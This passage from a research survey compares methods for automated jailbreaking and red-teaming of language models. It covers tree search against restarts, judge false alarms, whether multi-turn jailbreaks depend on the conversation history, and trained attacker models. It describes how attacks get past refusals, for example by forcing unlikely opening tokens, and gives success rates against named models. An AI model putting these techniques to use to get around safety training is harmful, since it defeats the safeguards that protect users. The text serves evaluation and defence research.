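| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

The largest gap was on Llama 3.1 8B, where Boa succeeded on 31 requests and sampling on 15. On six of the eight models, Boa led by only three to five requests, which could be chance on any one model, but it led on all eight.

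Ordinary beam search did slightly worse than sampling overall, succeeding 222 times across the eight models compared with 234. Beam search and Boa both branch, but beam search ranks replies by probability, and a safety-trained model's most probable replies are refusals. Boa ranks them by a judge's assessment of where they are heading. The difference between the two methods fits the earlier argument that branching needs a score that predicts progress.

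Boa relies on two things that a tester searching over conversations lacks. It needs the probability of each possible next token, which many providers of closed models don't reveal. It also chooses the target's words, whereas the tester chooses only the user's messages. Near the start of a reply, Boa tries improbable tokens as readily as probable ones, so it can get past the usual opening of a refusal and let the target continue from there. Sampling reaches these improbable openings only as often as the target would produce them.

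The harmful replies that Boa finds may also occur far less often than once in 10,000 attempts. Lin and colleagues describe their limit as allowing failures that might appear at that rate. But the limit compares a reply's probability with that of a typical reply of the same length, and any particular long reply is extremely improbable.

The result still shows that a good score can make tree search worth the compute when a few early choices decide the outcome. It doesn't show whether the turns of a conversation work like the opening tokens of a reply.

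### The comparisons so far

This table lists the comparisons from this and earlier sections between branching and simpler methods, and a few between different kinds of repeated attempts.

| Comparison | What branched | What was equal | Which side won | What was left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues: TAP against 40 repeats without branching | Rewrites of a message | Attacker, judge and topic filter | TAP, 84% to 48% | The filter ended many repeats early |
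| He and colleagues: TAP against best-of-N | Rewrites of a message | Target calls | TAP up to 10 calls, best-of-N from 50 | Only TAP had an attacker model |
| *Red-TTT*: TAP against independent sampling | Rewrites of a message | Attacker generations | Sampling, in 12 of 12 settings | Target calls, attacker's instructions |
| *JailbreakSkill*: TAP against prepared approaches | Rewrites of a message | Limit of 10 target calls | Prepared approaches | Knowledge gained before the test |
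| Ehghaghi and colleagues: PAIR against template draws | Nothing | Computation | Draws, to reach 50% success | Source of the prompts |
| Zhou: Tempest against GOAT | Conversation turns | Goals and targets | Tempest, 97% to 87.9% on GPT-4 | Calls, and probably attacker and judge |
| Zhou: Tempest with five branches against one | Conversation turns | Attacker and judge | Five branches, 97% to 41% | Target calls |
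| Yan and colleagues: MUSE against ActorAttack | Conversation turns | Goals and targets | MUSE, 37.8% to 20.9% | Attacker and calls |
| DAMON with up to ten rounds against one | Ways of splitting a request | Attacker and judge | Ten rounds, 86.0% to 77.2% | Number of conversations |
| Jao and Lampinen: random pruning against Petri | Conversation turns | Tokens | Random pruning, 0.72 to 0.57 at 27B | The auditor's task, number of replies |
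| Jao and Lampinen: probes against random pruning | Conversation turns | Target calls, auditor and judge | Probes, by 0.06 to 0.10 | No restarts for comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues: one strategy against a planned pool | Nothing | Number of runs | About even | Calls per run |
| Skapars and Manino: beam search against eight fresh conversations | Text within replies | Computing time | About even | One small model and one behaviour |
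| Lin and colleagues: Boa against sampling | Tokens within a reply | Tokens | Boa, 24.2% to 11.7% on Llama 3.1 8B | Only Boa could force unlikely tokens |
| Allamanis and Yin: equal branching against restarts | Attempts to tell two programs apart | Model calls | About even | Not a conversation |
| Misaki and colleagues: AB-MCTS against repeated sampling | Versions of a program | Model calls | AB-MCTS, mostly at larger budgets | Not a conversation |
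| Cinquin and colleagues: tree search against eight attempts | Steps of a maths solution | Problems | About even | The trees generated more text |

In the rows where branching wins by the widest margins, the methods had unequal numbers of attempts or the repeats were cut short. When the attempts are more closely matched, the result is often a tie or depends on the size of the budget. No row compares beam search over conversation turns with fresh conversations on the same budget.

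### The missing experiment

This comparison would be easiest to run in Jao and Lampinen's audits, which lack only an arm of eight fresh twelve-turn conversations with the same auditor, the same judge and the same budget of 96 target calls. With 18 behaviours and ten runs of each, that arm would take 17,280 target calls per model, a little over half as many as Young's study of Tempest.

The auditor would need the same instructions in both arms and should write every candidate separately, so that the beam search gets no extra variety. A fuller experiment would have four arms, testing beam search and restarts each with and without notes on earlier attempts. That would separate the value of returning to a good position from the value of remembering what worked.

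Methods that make the same number of target calls can still use different amounts of total compute. If the judge scores every reply, eight restarts take as many model calls as a probe-ranked beam search, once the probe exists. The judge-ranked search takes twice as many, enough for 16 restarts. Counting tokens would give a more exact comparison.

Both arms also need the same stopping rule. They can either use the whole budget and compare peak scores, or stop at the first reply that counts as a failure and compare the average budget used, including searches that find no failure. If a beam search sends eight messages at once, all eight should count against its budget, even if the first one succeeds.

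The tester should repeat the comparison with longer conversations, where branching can save more calls. A beam search with the same width and a thirty-turn limit makes 240 target calls, enough for eight thirty-turn restarts.

The comparison would be most informative on goals where restarts usually fail. In *Red-TTT*, an attacker sampling independently against Llama 3 8B succeeded on 49% of requests after 120 attempts, and needed roughly 17 times as many attempts to reach 66%. Branching can help most when extra restarts add so few successes. To measure the gain fairly, the tester would run both a beam search and a second batch of restarts on the goals that the first batch missed, because some of the new restarts would succeed by luck.

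## Are the failures real, and do they depend on the path?

Every success rate and peak score so far depends on a judge, and judges sometimes label harmless replies as failures. Searching makes this problem worse because it reports the highest of many scores, and the reply with that score may be the one the judge overrated most rather than the most harmful one.

### A 62% chance of a false alarm

Suppose the target never fails, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the judge's errors are independent, a search that scores 96 replies gets at least one false alarm with probability

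1 − 0.99⁹⁶ = 62%

If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a failure each time it gives a score, scoring every reply in a twelve-turn conversation gives an 11% chance of at least one false failure. Over eight restarts, that chance rises to 62%, the same as for a beam search with 96 scored replies. It is only 8% if the judge scores each of the eight finished conversations once. A fair comparison between restarts and beam search therefore needs the same number of judge scores as well as the same number of target calls.

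False alarms mislead most when real failures are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to work out what share of flagged replies are real failures:

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the share of all replies that are real failures, η is the share of real failures the judge flags, and φ is the share of harmless replies it flags. If one reply in 1,000 is a real failure, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 1% of harmless replies, about 8% of the flagged replies are real failures. The paper describes a test in which most of the many reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the scorer was matching.

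A judge's errors are probably not independent. *ATTCK-R* (2026) notes that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread similar ones. If errors always came in groups of eight similar replies, 96 scores would amount to 12 independent ones, and the chance of a false alarm would fall from 62% to 11%. But each false alarm would then appear eight times and look well supported.

Pruning by the judge's score can compound the judge's errors. When the judge overrates a branch, the search keeps and extends it, and the new replies may contain whatever misled the judge the first time. Random pruning doesn't favor such branches.

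### Selecting and confirming with the same judge

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring repeated attempts. In the first, a separate scorer picks the most promising reply, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In the second, the judge checks every reply, and a success is counted if it flags any of them. For the same replies, the second method can never give a lower success rate, and it gives the judge many more chances to make a mistake. A peak score has the same weakness. In Jao and Lampinen's audits, one model ranked the branches and another produced the final scores, but the result was still the highest of up to 96 scores from a single judge.

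Checking the flagged replies afterwards is useful but limited. *REPRO* (2026), which reports a 100% success rate, re-scored its successful attacks with the benchmarks' own rubrics and found no false positives. The paper acknowledges that this can't put an upper limit on the share of false successes, because the scores of the judge under test had guided the search and determined which attacks were re-scored. Setting that limit would require scoring by people or by another judge that wasn't used in the search.

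*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance on average. These replies are harder to judge than ordinary ones because one judge had already flagged them, but the same is true of the replies that a search selects.

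The paper also finds that best-of-N sampling benefits from false positives more than other attacks do. This could partly explain why best-of-N led TAP after 100 calls in He and colleagues' comparison. However, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that repeated sampling was often less affected by false positives than a single reply was, because most runs contained several harmful replies. Two people checked 400 flagged replies for that analysis.

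Both results support collecting several flagged replies for each goal. If half of all flagged replies are false alarms and the errors are independent, three flagged replies will all be false alarms only 12.5% of the time. In a beam search, the replies should come from separate branches, because siblings share most of their text and the judge may misclassify them in the same way.

### When three judges have to agree

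In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues measured how much success rates depend on the judge. For attacks with up to 50 interactions, they first counted successes with each attack's own judge, then counted only those that three judges all accepted. Two of these three judges give a yes-or-no answer, and the third uses a five-point scale.

| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
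|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door fell from third place to last, while Crescendo lost less than ten points. The attacks with the largest drops had the most permissive judges.

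Some rejected successes are real failures. If each judge independently missed 10% of real failures, all three would confirm only 73% of them. A permissive judge can also end an attack too early. Foot-in-the-Door might have reached more real failures if its judge had rejected weak successes and let the conversation continue.

Chain of Attack's successes on GPT-5 were about as reliable with 50 interactions as with 10. The larger budget raised its success rate by 35 points under its own judge and by 9.5 points, from 11.3% to 20.8%, when all three judges had to agree. At both budgets, the three judges confirmed about a quarter of the successes its own judge counted.

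### Judges that react to the description of the test

Judges can also make systematic errors. Audit prompts contain the behaviour's name, scenario labels and the auditor's instructions. A judge that reads these might score a conversation highly because it is about blackmail, even if the target never blackmailed anyone. A Value Probe trained on such scores would learn the same error. Jao and Lampinen list five checks for this kind of error.

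- Remove the behaviour names, scenario labels and auditor's instructions from a sample of transcripts and judge them again. A large change in the scores means the judge was relying on that information.
- Give the judge the scenario without any of the target's replies. The scores should be at the bottom of the scale.
- Train a probe on some scenarios and test it on others, so that recognising a scenario doesn't help.
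- Train a probe on activations from the scenario text alone, before the target has replied. It should predict the judge's label no better than chance.
- Shuffle the labels between scenarios and train the probe again. If it still does well, it is using surface features.

Jao and Lampinen say an experiment must meet these five conditions before they trust its scores, but they report no results for any of them. The final judge's prompt names the behaviour and can include a scoring guide and the target's system prompt, but it tells the judge to score the target's replies rather than the auditor's intent.

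A leak that raised every score equally would not affect the comparison between search methods, since all of them used the same scenarios. But a probe trained on leaky scores could favor conversations that mention the behaviour explicitly, and a final judge with the same weakness would overrate those conversations. The missing results are therefore needed to judge the probes' lead over random pruning.

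### How to test whether a failure needed its path

Even a real failure may not depend on the earlier turns. A tester can check this by changing the conversation history while keeping the last message fixed.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the last message many times after the full history | The failure recurs often | The target fails reliably from this position |
| | The failure never recurs | The first result was a rare reply or a judge's mistake |
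| Send the last message in new conversations | The failure rate stays the same | The history was unnecessary |
| | The failure rate falls | Something in the history mattered |
| Remove some earlier turns | The failure rate stays the same | Those turns were unnecessary |
| Put the earlier turns in a different order | The failure rate falls | Their order mattered as well as their content |
| Replace the target's earlier replies with neutral text | The failure rate falls | The target's own replies contributed |

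The original failure can't count as one of the replays, because the tester chose that conversation for having failed. A small sample can also make the history look necessary when it isn't. If the true failure rate is 10% with or without the history, 20 new conversations will contain no failures 12% of the time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) carefully test for path dependence in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, though on ordinary tasks such as coding and maths. They took conversations in which a model had done worse than when given the whole task at once, replaced one of its earlier replies with a neutral word, and replayed the same user messages. In 151 of 237 conversations, at least one replacement improved the result.

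A conversation chosen for its poor result can turn out better on replay by chance, so some conversations were also replayed unchanged as a control. Replacing a reply still did better than this control, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. When 60 of the replacements with the largest effects were repeated, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs, even at temperature 0. One replay is therefore not enough to show that a turn mattered.

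### Some jailbreaks depend on order

The best evidence that jailbreaks depend on the path comes from *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the final request fixed and changed the turns before it. Shuffling those turns made the target much less likely to comply, although their content was the same. Cutting the history short or inserting a refusal also reduced compliance.

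A related experiment suggests that many of the failures didn't depend on the conversation history. Removing the history entirely, so that the attack became a series of single messages, cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B by 25.5%. The full method had succeeded on 94% of goals, so it would still have succeeded on about 70% without the history. The attack follows one conversation with retries, so these results don't show how often a tree search finds path-dependent failures.

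*SoK* (2026) compared conversations of similar length and found that how they were organised helped beyond the effect of sending more messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a possible explanation. By the end of a Crescendo conversation, the target's internal representation of a harmful reply was closer to that of harmless replies.

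Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *One-Shot is Enough* that multi-turn conversations still work as attacks when condensed into a single prompt. The target's earlier replies were therefore often unnecessary, although the content of the user's earlier turns may still have mattered.

### About half the messages are enough

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed messages from the start of successful attacks and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that reaches the original score again, within a small tolerance.

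For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the conversation, or about 2.6 messages. For two-turn attacks, it averaged 73% with one attack method and 68% with another. A two-turn attack can only have a horizon of 50% or 100%, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively, and those attacks would fail the test for path dependence.

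The method may underestimate how much history an attack needs. It tries one message, then two, and so on, and stops at the first success. If each of the four shorter versions of a five-turn attack had a 30% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating each replay to get a more reliable estimate.

*Not All Turns Matter* removed one earlier turn at a time, then had the target answer the final message again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of removals turned the failure into a safe reply. But if the target's replies vary randomly, some failures would disappear even with the full history. Chance alone could explain nearly the whole result if the failure recurred only 53% of the time, whichever turn was removed. Repeating the test with nothing removed would show how much of the 47.1% is due to chance.

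Wei and colleagues also distinguish recovering an attack from discovering it. An early turn may give the attacker information it uses to write a better message later, even if the target would fail without that turn. So tree search could be a good way to find failures that a single message can reproduce.

The next experiment tests how much it helps to return to a promising position. Two attack methods ran for five turns against six targets, and each unsuccessful conversation then got five more turns. The table gives the average rise in success rate, in percentage points.

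| Where the extra turns began | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| End of the failed conversation | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| Highest-scoring turn, with its full history | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Highest-scoring turn, with a shortened history | 17.4 | 19.2 |

Returning to the best turn helped one method slightly and the other not at all. Shortening the history helped more, which suggests that the earlier turns often hindered the attack. Finding the shorter history took extra replays, so the budgets weren't equal. The experiment also didn't use the five extra turns to start a new conversation, which would have removed the old history.

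### The turn at which failures appear

*Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues, 2024) gave an early measurement of how harm scores change over a conversation. When the open model Mixtral was both attacker and target, scores rose during the first few turns, but the gains faded after three or four. The paper also compared one five-turn conversation with five separate messages from an attacker that could see its earlier attempts. Each approach did better on two of the four targets.

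More recent attacks often succeed sooner. In *PsychJail* (2026), the median turn of success was the first for all four targets, and the mean ranged from 1.20 to 1.37. The attacker had been trained to succeed early, so another attacker might take longer. In *ADVERSA* (2026), 15 conversations of up to ten rounds produced four jailbreaks, three in the first round and one in the second.

Counting first failures at each turn can make late turns look safer than they are. If every turn had a 20% chance of failure, 20% of conversations would first fail at turn one and only 8% at turn five, because fewer conversations would be left. Dividing each turn's first failures by the number of conversations that had not yet failed removes this effect. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, *PsychJail*'s attacker succeeded on 64% of requests at the first turn, 44% of the remaining requests at the second, and 6% of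 those left at the third. The decline is therefore real, though the requests left by the third turn were probably harder.

Some failures take several rounds to appear. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measured how long models took to become inconsistent under pressure, which is different from giving harmful answers. The median was about four rounds in the highest-risk conversations and about eight, the maximum length, in the lowest-risk ones.

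Even path-dependent jailbreaks may need only a few turns. Li, Zhang and colleagues tracked an internal signal associated with refusal in Llama 3 8B. The signal fell from 2.35 to 0.13 after the first turn of their attack, then to about zero over the next two. If most of the change happens this early, a restart can reproduce it in a few calls.

### What the tree-search papers have tested

TAP can't find path-dependent failures, and at least 85 of Tempest's 100 successes against Mistral Large 3 came from the first message. For Tempest's other targets, and for DAMON and LLaVAShield's search, success rates alone don't show which failures depended on the path and which a single message would have triggered.

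MUSE comes closest to testing path dependence. The original harmful question succeeded about twelve times as often when it followed a conversation history found by the search as when it was asked alone, so most of MUSE's successes probably needed some history. However, the judge scored many answers for each goal during the search, which gave it more chances to wrongly count an answer as a success. The comparison also doesn't show which turns mattered, whether their order mattered, or whether one longer message with the same content would have worked.

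Jao and Lampinen's audits cover behaviours such as sycophancy, which may depend more on a long conversation than jailbreaks do. But Jao and Lampinen give only peak scores. They don't say at which turn each behaviour appeared, and they report no replays of the last message in a new conversation. A tester could take the highest-scoring reply from each of the 180 audits for one search method and model, then resend the message that prompted it 20 times with the full history and 20 times without it. This would take 7,200 target calls, less than half as many as the missing test of restarts. Where the message makes no sense on its own, the tester could keep the user's earlier messages and replace the target's replies with neutral text.

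## Do search trees help to train attackers and defences?

The searches in earlier sections begin again for every goal, so the five-hundredth TAP search costs about as much as the first. Training an attacker moves most of the spending to the start. If training costs F and each later attack costs c, testing G goals costs

F + G × c

A large F can be worthwhile if the attacker then handles many goals with little effort for each. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, therefore favor attackers that testers can train once and reuse. *Red-TTT* falls between the two approaches because it keeps training its attacker during the attack.

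Search trees might help with training in two ways. Branches that share their opening turns provide a larger number of complete conversations for the same number of target calls. Comparing branches that split at one turn also shows how much that turn mattered.

### DialTree's branching conversations

DialTree is the trained attacker mentioned earlier, whose success rate rose over the first four turns. The paper came out in October 2025, and a revision followed in March 2026. The attacker is Llama 3.1 8B, trained first on 397 example conversations and then on 500 goals against a much smaller target, Llama 3.2 1B.

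For each goal, the attacker grows a tree up to five turns deep and writes four candidate messages at every live node. Three rules limit the tree.

- The attacker has to write its reasoning and then its message in a fixed layout. The search deletes any candidate that breaks the layout.
- A classifier estimates whether each message follows from the goal, contradicts it or does neither. The search deletes the message if "follows" and "neither" have a combined probability below 90%.
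- At most 32 conversations stay alive after each turn.

The topic rule is lenient, because a message unrelated to the goal should count as "neither" and stay in the tree. The published algorithm also doesn't rank branches by the target's replies, so it never prunes by score. A small safety classifier, HarmAug-Guard, identifies the jailbreaks only after the tree is complete, and those conversations earn a positive reward.

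The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each conversation's reward with those of the others for the same goal:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the messages in above-average conversations more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. Suppose a tree has eight conversations, four that open with message X and four that open with message Y. Three of the X conversations succeed, and one of the Y conversations does. Each success then gets +1 and each failure −1, so X gets a total of +2 and Y gets −2. In eight independent conversations, each with a different opening, a good opening followed by a bad later turn would get −1 like any other failure.

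When training makes a failed conversation less likely, it also makes that conversation's correct layout less likely. Without a fix, nearly all conversations were malformed within 40 training steps. DialTree excludes the layout tokens from the update for below-average conversations, which kept the malformed share below half for most of training.

### How much of the gain comes from the tree

With one conversation per request, DialTree succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across 12 target models. This was 44.2 percentage points higher than X-Teaming, the best earlier method in the comparison. Six targets were closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4), and six were open (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and GPT-OSS 20B). GPT-4o judged the replies, so the attacker couldn't gain from errors specific to HarmAug-Guard.

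To measure the tree's contribution, DialTree also trained an attacker on independent conversations, with the same 200 goals, training settings and filters. This smaller experiment used two candidates per node and left out Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS 20B. Across the ten remaining targets, attack success averaged 43.9% before reinforcement learning, 68.8% after training on independent conversations and 77.3% after training on trees. Reinforcement learning without the tree therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement.

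The filters mattered more than the branching, as the averages over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B show.

| Training conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tree, both filters | 76.2% |
| Tree, no topic filter | 69.3% |
| Tree, no format filter | 65.5% |
| Tree, neither filter | 51.2% |
| Independent, both filters | 66.3% |

The comparison doesn't fix the number of model calls, which probably favors independent conversations. A tree with two candidates per node produces 32 five-turn conversations from 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 target calls, while 32 independent conversations take 160. The filters shouldn't bias the result as they did in TAP's ablation. If each message has a 90% chance of passing the filters, both methods end with about 19 full-length conversations on average.

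Chance is a bigger concern. When DialTree's training was repeated five times, the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 3 to 11 points across the five closed targets tested and averaged about 6. If success rates on all targets rose and fell together, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, as large as the tree's lead. Training on 100, 200, 500 and 1,200 goals gave success rates on GPT-4o of 54.5%, 77.5%, 51% and 59.5%. The comparison with independent conversations used 200 goals, DialTree's best setting, which may also have inflated the tree's lead.

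### Trees and independent attempts at equal cost

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the budget more carefully, though for agents that answer questions with a search engine. Their method runs some complete attempts, picks random points in them and continues from each point again. A random point is halfway through on average, so each extra attempt uses about half as much of the budget as a new one. Two complete attempts with two extra branches each therefore give six attempts on the budget of four.

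The table shows the share of questions needing several lookups that Qwen2.5 3B answered correctly after training. Where the researchers tried several tree shapes, it gives the range of results.

| Budget per question, in complete attempts | Independent | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 35.1–36.4% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 36.1–37.3% |

The tree scored higher at every budget, and its lead was by far the largest at the smallest budget. On questions that usually need one lookup, its lead at the largest budget was half a point or less, because the trees for those questions are shallow.

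With a budget of four, using the tree only to collect more attempts raised the score from 31.8% to 33.8%. Adding comparisons between branches of the same tree raised it to 36.8%, so learning which step mattered helped more than the extra attempts did. Neither gain required a score that predicts success early, because the branch points were random. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses such a score to stop unpromising branches early and reports gains of up to 5.0 points on software tasks.

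A correct answer is easier to check than a harmful reply, so these results may not carry over to red-teaming. Independent conversations can also provide credit for individual turns. Park and colleagues compare all the conversations for a goal at the same turn number, separating the score at that turn from the scores that follow:

credit = w₁ × (current score relative to the group) + w₂ × (later scores relative to the group)

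Two versions of this attacker averaged success rates of 98.3% and 97.9% over four targets and three sets of requests. SEMA, an attacker trained with one reward per conversation, averaged 86.6%. But the higher-scoring method needs a judge score for every turn, while a tree can assign credit from final outcomes alone. Independent conversations also have different histories by the third turn, so a low score may be due to an earlier message.

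### When training pays for itself

DialTree's trained attacker averaged 2.8 target calls per goal, while TAP used about 40 in the same study. One training tree would take up to 340 calls if every candidate passed the filters and received a reply before the limit of 32 applied, so ten passes over 500 goals would take up to 1.7 million. The trained attacker uses about 37 fewer calls per goal than TAP, so a tester would need to attack roughly 46,000 goals to save 1.7 million calls.

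But the training calls go to a model with one billion parameters. A call to a 70-billion-parameter target takes about 70 times as much computation, so the same saving would offset the computation used for the training calls after about 650 goals. This estimate excludes the attacker's own computation, which is substantial because training has to update its eight billion parameters.

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that writes all its messages at once, before the target replies to any of them. Writing one attack took 666 tokens and 0.05 seconds, compared with 84,122 tokens and 2.7 seconds for GOAT. These figures include the target's replies to GOAT while it writes an attack, but not the calls needed to deliver the new attacker's messages. The new attacker also can't change its later messages if the target refuses the first. Training cost about $24 in fees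 for the outside models that scored the conversations, plus computing time.

### Attackers that repeat their successes

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to find a second approach once one works. Song and colleagues added rewards for approaches that were rare among the other conversations for the same goal, and for wording that differed from those conversations. Only sufficiently successful attacks could earn these rewards.

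Variety here is the average distance between numerical representations of the messages, after removing the information about which request each message served. The table gives success rates on AdvBench within ten attempts. SEMA, TROJail and CoFiBreak are trained attackers, unlike Crescendo.

| Attacker | Variety | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 0.174 | 97.1% | 24.4% | 26.9% |
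| Crescendo | 0.259 | 85.8% | 36.0% | 17.7% |
| TROJail | 0.340 | 65.8% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| CoFiBreak | 0.363 | 98.8% | 71.0% | 20.0% |

SEMA and CoFiBreak had almost equal success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, the model CoFiBreak trained against, but their rates differed widely on Claude Opus 4.6. Across equal numbers of successful attacks on three newer models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct approaches as SEMA. Variety doesn't guarantee success, since TROJail's attacks were nearly as varied and did poorly. The approaches that worked best differed between targets, so a low success rate from a repetitive attacker is weak evidence that a new model is safe.

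DialTree measured repeated wording during training, with lower scores meaning more variety. The score fell from 0.554 with one candidate per node to 0.160 with four, then rose to 0.269 with eight because many candidates were similar. Branches share their early messages, so branching alone should make conversations more alike. The lower scores probably come from what the attackers learned or from a measure that doesn't fully count shared turns.

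### A strategy tree that outlives one search

A tester can also keep the tree itself. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition between teams that attack and defend AI coding assistants. One component stores a tree of strategies rather than conversations. Its levels alternate between the attacker's strategy and the target's response, which a classifier labels as, for example, "refusing" or "complying". Because the nodes don't contain the messages, the attacker can reuse the tree for other goals and targets.

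Each conversation lasts five turns. A success counts toward every node on its path, but at most once per node in each conversation. While building the tree, the system adds new strategies and removes branches with low success rates. When attacking, it follows the strategies with the highest recorded success rates.

Horal and colleagues filled the tree through conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested it on that model and three others. The attackers were DeepSeek V3 and a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on DeepSeek's successful conversations. The last column gives the highest success rate among the team's other attacks.

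| Target | Tree, DeepSeek V3 | Tree, trained Llama | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 74% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91% | 91% | Not reported |

Success was higher on the Llama models than on Claude, and Horal and colleagues conclude from this that the strategies transfer well. But Llama 3.1 8B was also easier for the other attacks. The tree outperformed those attacks only on the model used to fill it, which suggests that some of what it stored was specific to that model. The tree's contribution remains unknown because the attacks used different attacker models and no test compared the tree's strategies with randomly chosen ones using the same attacker.

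In the second tournament, the system's planner rarely chose the strategy tree. Horal and colleagues suggest that the tree's style differed too much from ordinary coding requests. The whole system's final success rate fell from 34.9% in the second tournament to 12.3% in the third. They attribute the drop partly to stronger defences, a sign that stored strategies can go out of date.

### Turning a search into safety training

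Yan and colleagues used MUSE's Monte Carlo searches against Llama 3 8B to produce safety training data. For every successful attack, they kept the conversation and the unsafe reply, and had the model write a safer one. They did the same for earlier turns whose share of successful rollouts exceeded a threshold. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the safer reply relative to the original.

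Including the earlier turns is meant to stop an attack before the harmful request arrives. But the share of a turn's visits that end in success can be a crude measure of risk. If a search succeeds in its first rollout, the one turn it stores has one visit and one success, so it counts as high-risk whether or not it helped the attack.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate on HarmBench before training, after ordinary DPO and after MUSE's training.

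| Model | MUSE | ActorAttack | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0 / 3.5 / 1.5% | 14.0 / 4.0 / 1.0% | 11.0 / 1.0 / 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.5 / 7.0 / 5.5% | 13.0 / 4.5 / 4.0% | 11.0 / 3.5 / 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.5 / 54.5 / 47.5% | 57.0 / 38.5 / 14.5% | 39.0 / 20.0 / 16.5% |

The nine rates averaged 33.8% before training, 15.2% after ordinary DPO and 10.4% after MUSE's version. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary preference training. Half of the further gain from MUSE's version came from one result, Qwen2.5 against ActorAttack. Qwen2.5 still failed on nearly half the requests when MUSE attacked it, perhaps because the training conversations came from searches against a Llama model.

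Scores on maths, general knowledge and science questions changed little. MT-Bench scores for conversation quality, out of ten, fell from 7.14 to 6.71 for Llama 3 8B and by 0.04 and 0.13 for the other two models. Yan and colleagues report no statistically significant loss of ability, but none of these tests measures how often the trained models refuse harmless requests.

Li and Song, whose search rewrites single messages, update the attacker and the defender in rounds and keep more information from each search. An attack counts as more difficult if few attempts succeeded or if it took more rewrites to find:

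difficulty = 1 − success rate / number of rewrites

A single rewrite that worked half the time scores 0.5, while a chain of eight that always worked scores 0.875, so depth can outweigh reliability. Removing these weights raised the attack success rate against the trained defender by 3.7%. Removing attacks that still worked after an earlier round of defence training raised it by 5.0%, so retesting old successes was at least as useful as recording how the search had found them.

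### Defences against attacks from elsewhere

Yan and colleagues also tested their defence on single-message attacks not used in its training. The table gives the attacks' success rates before and after MUSE's safety training.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9.5% → 0% | 22.0% → 0% | 19.0% → 2.0% |
| CipherChat | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 68.5% → 43.0% |
| CodeAttack | 27.5% → 26.0% | 59.0% → 48.5% | 35.5% → 31.5% |
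| MultiLingual | 80.0% → 42.5% | 63.5% → 41.0% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

The training nearly eliminated PAIR's successes, but it barely affected CodeAttack on Llama 3 8B and had no effect against MultiLingual on Qwen2.5. PAIR writes ordinary prose, as MUSE's attacker does, while CodeAttack disguises requests as programming tasks and MultiLingual translates them. A search that never uses code or translation produces no examples of either for training the defence.

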